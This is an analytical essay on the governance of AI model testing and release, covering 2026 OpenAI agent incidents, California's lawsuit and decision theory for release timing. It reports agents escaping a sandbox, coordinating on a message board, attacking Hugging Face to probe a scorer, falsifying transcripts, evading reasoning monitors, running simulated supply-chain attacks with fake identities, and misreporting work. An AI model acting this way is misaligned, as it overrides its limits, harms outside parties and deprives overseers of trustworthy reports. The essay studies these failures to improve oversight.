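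CERN did not set up its second safety group until 2007, when it had nearly finished a machine that cost at least $10 billion. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in an environmental case of a human instinct "not to tear down projects once they are built". A developer that has spent billions of dollars training a model will be similarly reluctant to hold it back when somebody asks whether to release it. A review that begins only then is also too late to prevent any harm the model does during training or internal tests.

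## OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents and California's lawsuit

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test, when the company had no release decision to make. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell.

### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find weaknesses in software and use them to break in. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to customers, and a prototype of about the same size that it had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. Both ran as agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

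That choice was defensible, because a developer that tests a model only with its safeguards on may badly underestimate what a thief who removed them could do. But without the safeguards, the developer has to rely more on the sandbox, which failed in July.

### Two months of warnings

The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent that couldn't finish its task offline tried to reach the internet and failed |
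| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another, which grew into a message board |
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of a shared service in the research environment |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
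| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI discovered the takeover, shut the service down and made repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and started a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led the company to evidence that its agents were responsible |

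Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Four days later, OpenAI (2026) announced its role.

The two sides differ slightly on how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company began investigating because of its own monitoring and then contacted Hugging Face. On either account, nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. The alert that led to the discovery came six days after the attack ended and concerned a different intrusion.

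OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. But the decision of 27 June can be questioned even without hindsight, because the responders already knew that agents in a hacking test had improvised a message board and were using a shared service to move around the research network. In their defense, alerts are expected during a hacking test, and nothing they had found showed that the agents were attacking another company.

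That defense is much weaker for the restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its own services, and it had spent only two days on repairs. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day.

One team had noticed the message board in May, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it, or understand its significance, when they made the repairs in July. Blue Bell's positive listeria tests similarly did not reach the people with the power to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

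### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three researchers from outside AI safety groups, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

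Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

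This kind of harm was easier to foresee than the exact chain of events, which nobody could have predicted. The first entry in the table is an agent that had a blocked task and tried to get out, and OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a common problem in training.

The investigators found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In these passages, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. A developer therefore can't fully rely on such records to supervise its agents.

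The investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of how carefully OpenAI's staff behaved. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The escapes in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted this. They admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders, but they stand by the report's findings. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the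 access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

METR has since asked for broader investigations to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

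### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the operating company, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The claim of unfair competition concerns misleading statements about safety and unauthorized access to other people's systems. The claim of public nuisance concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing poses to a large number of people. The state's main allegations are these:

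- OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. It had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models could be deceptive and destructive, yet it removed their safeguards during experiments.
- OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.
- OpenAI broke its own internal policies and went on testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.
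- OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).
- OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but doesn't claim firsthand knowledge. IBTimes UK points out that the figure of 80 counts losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the 80 may have been trivial.

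The state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. According to the state, this and similar incidents were discovered after the attack. If so, the June incident is weak evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, but much better evidence that OpenAI could not see what its agents were doing.

### What the state wants

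California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money or property obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If it instead counted one per defendant for each person OpenAI misled, and there were a million such people, the penalties would be $5 billion. But the order to change how OpenAI tests its models probably matters more than either sum, since it could prevent another attack.

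California named no executive or director, but it left room to add defendants. In a separate nuisance suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General is trying to hold Altman personally liable for what the state calls reckless and willful conduct.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the company's response to the attack "extensive and transparent". He told reporters that OpenAI had published its own technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had also created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. Pusateri said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

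The evidence supports parts of this reply well. OpenAI announced its role the day after finding evidence of it, and the technical report contains the most damaging facts in the case, including the advice of 27 June. The known harm was also limited. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

OpenAI can also argue that it ran the test for safety, since a developer has to know what a model can do before designing safeguards for it. That is a good reason to test, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to run this test in this sandbox, or why it could not have waited longer before restarting on 7 July.

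OpenAI concludes in its own report that the guardrails in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. It couldn't let those guardrails block every hacking attempt, because then there would have been nothing to measure. But it could presumably have let them raise an alarm without blocking anything, at least when an agent attacked a computer outside the test.

Pusateri complained that California singled out OpenAI for a problem every major developer has. This is partly an argument from custom, which *The T.J. Hooper* limits. Some evidence suggests the problem is widespread. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. According to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии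 подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days before California sued OpenAI. They argued that the companies can't adequately control their systems and asked for a halt to further development.

California's allegations are unproven, and no court has ruled on them. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. OpenAI does not appear to have filed a formal answer by then.

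### Why this is not a fiduciary suit

A shareholder who sued OpenAI's directors over the attack would normally have to show that the directors had harmed the company. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, so its loss may be modest, and Hugging Face's losses would not count. Any money recovered would go to OpenAI, as the Boeing settlement went to Boeing.

Bonta sues on behalf of the people of California, so he doesn't need to show that a shareholder lost anything. Walter Wagner's suit over the Large Hadron Collider failed for lack of standing. Bonta's is less likely to fail for that reason, but Public Citizen and its partners may have trouble establishing standing.

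The business judgment rule protects directors from claims by their own company's shareholders. It is no defense to nuisance, because it doesn't govern what the company owes its neighbors. If a factory's fumes make a town sick, the factory can't defeat the town's claim by showing that its board read consultants' reports before approving the chimney.

California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. To rule on this claim, the court would have to compare the benefits and dangers of a business decision, which Chandler refused to do in *Citigroup*. The court would also count harm to outsiders, which a board serving only its stockholders can leave out.

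The result may depend on which alternative the court compares with OpenAI's test. OpenAI has a strong case if the alternative is no testing, because criminals might discover what a model can do before its developer does. If the court instead considers the same test run a month later in a better sandbox, waiting would have delayed OpenAI by only that month. The second comparison seems fairer, since OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments.

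A nuisance suit like this one still comes after harm has been done. California sued four months after an attack that did repairable damage, and the suit can prevent a later disaster only if the court acts quickly enough.

### The same facts under fiduciary standards

The table assumes that the state's allegations and OpenAI's dates are correct. Its entries for the trustee also assume that a single trustee made the decisions and owed a duty to the people at risk.

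| Fact | Trustee's prudence | Director's duty of care | Oversight duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff let the test continue on 27 June | Probably a breach, because a cautious person would have stopped to investigate | Weak, since the board did not make the decision | Weak, unless directors knew of the alert or had no system for hearing about such things |
| OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July | Probably a breach if nobody had looked hard for other ways out | Strong only if directors approved the restart without asking about the takeover | Strong only if directors knew of the takeover and made no effort to respond |
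| OpenAI broke its own policies | Good evidence of carelessness | Weak, as with Citigroup's internal standards | Strong if a statute made the policy binding and directors knew of the breach |
| OpenAI lost control over 80 times | Strong evidence of poor precautions | Useful if directors never asked about earlier failures | The best ground, if directors knew and did nothing |
| OpenAI overstated its supervision of tests | Could raise the level of skill expected, as in *Bartlett* | Little relevance | Strong if directors knew the statements were illegal |

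A trustee would probably lose on these facts, but OpenAI's directors probably would not owe damages for a breach of the duty of care, particularly if the company's charter has an exculpation clause.

The oversight claim depends on what the directors knew, which neither OpenAI's report nor the opening of the state's complaint establishes. OpenAI writes that its teams reported regularly to executive leadership once the July response was under way, but that doesn't show what the board was told. If minutes showed that directors had learned in May or June that agents were escaping and had done nothing, a shareholder would have a much better case than those who sued over Citigroup or SolarWinds.

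A shareholder would also want to know whether the test came under one of OpenAI's published safety frameworks, because California's SB 53 makes such frameworks binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally. It applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The prototype never had outside users, so the July test would fall under the framework only through that exception. A model that escapes its sandbox and falsifies its records seems to meet the exception, but a developer may not discover that the exception applies until after the escape.

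### A safety case before training

Because the danger can arise before release, a developer could be required to present a safety case before a training run or a hazardous test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for decisions about deployment. A safety case for training would have to show that the run itself is acceptably safe without any safeguards the developer plans to remove.

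Danger is harder to assess before a training run than before a release, when testers can examine the finished model. The abilities that make the model dangerous may not exist before training, so the developer has to forecast them and build containment for a model more capable than it expects. The fact that containment has held against today's agents is only weak evidence that it will hold against agents that training will make more persistent and better at cooperating.

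The case also has to cover the whole run. OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000, and each had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of finding a way out alone:

P(at least one escape) = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

An escape might involve only one agent if the agents can't communicate, but if they share a message board, the first to get out can help hundreds of others. To keep the chance of any escape in the run to 1%, the developer would have to reduce each agent's chance of escaping to about 1 in 2 million.

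No sandbox is perfect, so the developer must also show that somebody would detect an escape and stop the run before it caused serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI didn't stop the evaluations until 12 days after agents reached the internet. Monitoring would have to detect an escape within hours and use records that the agents can't alter. The case should also specify in advance which events end a run, so that on-call staff don't have to decide under pressure whether an alert is serious enough to stop it.

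A safety case written in April would probably have repeated the sandbox's mistaken assumption that agents could not communicate with one another. It could still have helped by putting that assumption in writing. When an OpenAI team noticed the message board in May, anyone who compared that observation with the document would have seen that the argument for safety no longer held.

### Who would accept the case

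A safety case is of limited use if the developer that writes it also decides whether it is good enough. Within OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee is the obvious body to review it, but the committee's power over training and internal tests is unclear. METR could assess the safety case, but under the terms of its July investigation it would have no power to reject it and would depend on the developer for access and future invitations.

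A public regulator could demand the evidence and forbid the run, and OpenAI has at least moved toward accepting one. In September 2026, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Congress could write such a rule to cover training as well as release. A rule that covered only release would not have applied to the July test.

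A developer might object that nobody can yet make a convincing case for the most capable models, so the requirement would amount to a ban. A ban seems right for a run whose failure could be permanent and worldwide, since a steward shouldn't start what nobody knows how to do safely. It would be excessive for a small experiment whose worst outcome is a broken server, so the standard of proof should rise with the possible harm.

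### Whether OpenAI's pauses followed this logic

OpenAI treated the takeover as a defect, repaired it and went ahead with the restart on 7 July. A safety case would have required it to explain why the agents were unlikely to find another weakness, or how it would catch them if they did.

OpenAI was much more cautious after 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym from running and sharply restricted the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which shows that withdrawing a model can be hard even inside the company that made it.

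The conditions for restarting were closer to a safety case, because staff who want to resume a test have to justify it. On 27 June, the test had continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. OpenAI now reviews each type of work separately, restricts its environment and network access, and requires monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests.

In August OpenAI went further and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also tightening sandboxing and permissions across its research systems. This pause came closest to a safety case before training, because OpenAI held back a run that had not yet hurt anyone,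 though it did so only after its agents had attacked another company.

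## OpenAI's decisions to release GPT-6 Astra and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI held back a training run for future versions of GPT-6 Astra, which it was preparing to release. It released Astra on 3 September. On 28 September, it announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, although the two models were similar.

### How OpenAI came to release Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "Critical" hacking ability if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)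 and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it placed a model at that level for the first time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, describes some of the evidence. Company experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and let it work without advice. After 29 hours Astra had developed an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

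After a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership decided that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Astra went first to a limited set of organizations and was due to reach paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The public version refuses most advanced hacking work, but vetted security teams can apply for a more permissive version. Monitoring software checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI admits that the monitors may miss misbehavior or catch it only after harm has occurred. It also found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating details in its written reasoning.

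Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days to assess Astra. Astra's reasoning indicated suspicion of a test in 41% or 51% of samples, depending on the settings, so Apollo did not count the model's low rate of misbehavior as substantial evidence either way. Irregular, a security firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. The lack of a successful attack fits poorly with the Critical designation, but OpenAI was right to rely on its own, more worrying tests, because an assessor's failure to elicit an attack from a model is weak evidence that nobody else could.

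### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

The most troubling outside result came from a test for supply-chain attacks by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In these attacks, a hacker hides malicious code in software that other programs depend on. AISI gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system.

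Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

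These figures don't predict how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking and designed the exercise to tempt the model. The rate also depended heavily on the instructions. In earlier results in OpenAI's system card, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

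AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target. But other models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. In an earlier AISI test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities while trying to get malicious code into an open-source project.

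OpenAI's own test suggested the opposite. OpenAI placed a vulnerable service beside the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to break into the service in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Both results could be right, because a model may learn to avoid one familiar kind of misconduct without learning to stay within its limits everywhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

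OpenAI deserves credit for publishing AISI's earlier figures. Those figures also show that the company released GPT-6 Astra knowing that an outside tester had seen the model attack off-limits targets.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behavior than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" or in how it described its work to users. OpenAI announced its decision to withhold the model on the same day that AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra, which was already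 on sale.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its standard can sometimes stop a release, because a company loses money by holding back a finished model. The standard itself is harder to identify. OpenAI defended GPT-6 Astra largely by comparing it with Sol, and it described GPT-6.1 Astra as worse than GPT-6 Astra. A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last would explain both decisions, but it would not set an acceptable level of danger.

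In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehavior by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times. In one case, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read workplace messages. Astra's rate is an improvement, at less than half of Sol's, but ten million such tasks would still produce about 6,300 serious flags. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* similarly argues that better behavior in the tested settings doesn't establish that Astra will respect its limits in every environment. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it misbehaves, so total harm could rise even while the rate falls.

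### What is public about each decision

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Hacking, biology, deception and respect for limits, with results | Deception and respect for limits, without figures |
| Outside assessors | AISI, Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and four private firms that tried to defeat the safeguards | Unknown |
| Threshold fixed beforehand | Yes, for hacking ability. No known figure for how much risk may remain | A "bar" with no known public definition |
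| Who decided | OpenAI's leadership, after the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Individual votes unknown | OpenAI. Individuals unknown |
| Dissent | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alternatives | OpenAI used delay and restricted access. Unknown whether anyone proposed not releasing it | Unknown whether OpenAI considered a restricted release |
| Means of withdrawal | OpenAI runs the model and can cut off tasks or accounts. No known rule for when it would withdraw the model | No public release to withdraw. Extent of internal use unknown |

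The public record of the Astra decision is fairly good by the standards of *Van Gorkom*. OpenAI took four weeks after its first warning, commissioned outside tests and published unfavorable results. But the record concerns staff and management, and doesn't show what the directors asked or whether the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, reviewed either model.

The public record on GPT-6.1 Astra is much less detailed, although withholding it was the more cautious decision. This is understandable, because an unreleased model can't hurt customers and a company has little reason to advertise its defects. But it leaves nobody outside OpenAI able to use the decision as a precedent. If the public knew how often GPT-6.1 had exceeded its authority, people could hold the next model to the same limit.

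### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later on 17 November, the day after California sued, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

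The first of those faults resembles one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have had a much milder form of it, and leaving out an obstacle is usually less serious than misreporting an action. Without figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the old standard or OpenAI lowered it.

In December, AISI's tests further supported the decision to treat Astra's hacking ability as Critical. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The median cost was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The result doesn't show that either model could reliably break into a real company, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router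 gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 paper on the development of natural areas, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why a decision-maker should be slower to do something irreversible when better information is on the way. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. If it waits, it can still build the dam next year, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. Waiting keeps both choices open until people know more about the valley's value. A planner who compares only the average costs and benefits of building today leaves out the value of that flexibility and will build too readily, even if he is not averse to risk.

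Suppose a developer has a model with a 90% chance of being safe. Releasing it gains 10 if it is safe and loses 80 if it isn't:

Release now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = +1

The developer can instead spend 1 on a test that catches 80% of unsafe models and never fails a safe one. It releases the model only if the model passes, so an unsafe model gets out 2% of the time:

Test first: 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 80 − 1 = +6.4

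Releasing at once has a positive expected value, so it looks acceptable on its own, but that value is 5.4 lower than the expected value of testing first. Even a weak test is worthwhile if it catches more than one in eight unsafe models.

The answer changes if the developer can withdraw an unsafe model after losing only 5:

Release now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = +8.5

Test first: 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 5 − 1 = +7.9

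Now the developer should release the model and watch it closely, because testing would cause a greater loss than the small losses it would prevent. The two options are equally good when an unsafe release causes a loss of 12.5. If withdrawal can fail, and failure causes a loss of 80, the developer should test first unless withdrawal works at least 90% of the time.

The case for waiting assumes that a decision-maker can learn more before acting, which only partly holds for AI. The government can learn about the valley without flooding it, but a developer learns some things about a model only when many people use it. This is a good argument for a staged release like Astra's, in which a few organizations find the early problems, unless a single failure among those few users could cause permanent harm.

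### Which releases a developer can undo

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, as Altman acknowledged in July 2025 when OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for more safety checks. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that this was the model's second delay. By the calculation above, extra testing is most valuable for releases that cannot be reversed.

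Astra runs on OpenAI's own computers, so the company can withdraw access to it, but not everything it has already produced.

| Event | What the developer can still reverse | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| It publishes the weights | Its own use of the model | Other people's copies |
| It sells access to the model | Future access | Attack code and advice that users already have |
| A rival trains a model on its answers | The rival's future access | Abilities the rival has already copied |
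| A thief takes the weights | The weakness that let the thief in | The stolen copy, which the thief can run without safeguards |
| An agent attacks an outside system | The agent's access | Stolen data and any lasting damage |

Stealing a model has much the same effect as publishing it, except that the thief may keep the copy secret. Encrypting Astra's saved versions therefore helps OpenAI stay able to withdraw the model, as well as protecting a trade secret. OpenAI's monitoring also has gaps. For some requests from software developers, the system can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation, because it can't link the requests to one another.

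Withholding GPT-6.1 was easily reversible. Customers could keep using the older Astra and had to wait seven weeks for a better one. When refusing means a delay of only a few weeks and releasing might cause permanent harm, a steward can refuse without being very sure of the danger.

### What delay costs defenders

Security teams trying to prevent attacks may lose the most from a delay. They often have to write a small working attack to show that a flaw is real. The public version of Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks in OpenAI's tests, and the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. While defenders wait, criminals may find the same flaws with other tools.

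They may not have to wait long for those tools. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, matched the hacking ability of a leading closed model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If defenders can expect a five-month head start, a one-month delay uses up a fifth of it. AISI cautions that open models may not match the largest recent jumps as quickly.

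Whether to test first also depends on the loss from delaying the release. Testing is worthwhile in the irreversible case unless that loss exceeds 6.4, almost two-thirds of the gain from a safe release, but in the reversible case the limit is only 0.4. The interests of defenders are therefore a strong reason to hurry a release that the developer can take back, but they rarely justify skipping a good test when the harm would be permanent.

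A developer can also give defenders much of a model's benefit without releasing it generally. OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found during testing to the software's makers, who could start repairs before any customer used the model. It then gave a small group of testers more permissive access. Both steps carry some risk, since a tester's account can be stolen, but far fewer people can misuse the model than after a general release.

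Delay may also hurt patients and scientists, and a developer can't compensate all of them with early access. The decision should account for those losses and for the possibility that a rival will release a similar model anyway. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to carry on.

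### Whether Sunstein's principle adds anything

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, criticizes the usual precautionary principle, under which governments should avoid an activity until someone proves it safe. He points out that inaction also has dangers, so the principle can rule out every option. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he defends a narrower principle for catastrophic harm, which has several versions, some stricter than others.

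Under the mildest version, decision-makers should count the full expected loss from a catastrophe, even an unlikely one. The example already does this, so the calculation doesn't change. The advice is still useful to a board because people often treat a 1% chance as zero.

A stronger version uses the same method but also counts the indirect effects of a disaster, such as panic and the loss of trust in institutions. If these raise the loss from 80 to 100, the value of releasing now falls from +1 to −1, while testing first is still worth +6.

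Sunstein also allows a margin of safety, arguing that people sensibly pay more for insurance than their average loss. If the developer counts the loss of 80 as 160, releasing now is worth −7 and testing first is worth +4.8. It would have to multiply the loss by more than five before it refused to release even a model that had passed the test. The margin lets the developer give up some expected value to avoid the worst outcome, but the principle doesn't set the margin's size.

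The strictest version applies when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Under it, the decision-maker compares the worst result of each option and chooses the least bad. If refusing to release the model is harmless, that means refusing. But if the only options are releasing now and testing first, it means releasing now. The worst result of testing first is −81, because the developer could take the loss from testing and still release an unsafe model. The rule is a bad guide to this decision because it recommends skipping a useful test for that reason.

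When the probabilities are uncertain, it is better to check a range of them. Releasing now loses on average if the chance that the model is unsafe is above 11.1%, but testing first gains on average until that chance reaches 34.6%. A steward who can't tell whether the chance is 5% or 30% therefore has a good reason to test first, even without applying Sunstein's strictest rule.

The example's loss of 80 suits a serious accident that people can survive, but it is far too small for human extinction. If extinction were the possible loss, passing the test would not be enough to justify release, because the model would still have a 2.2% chance of being unsafe, more than 100 times the earlier limit of 0.02% per decision.
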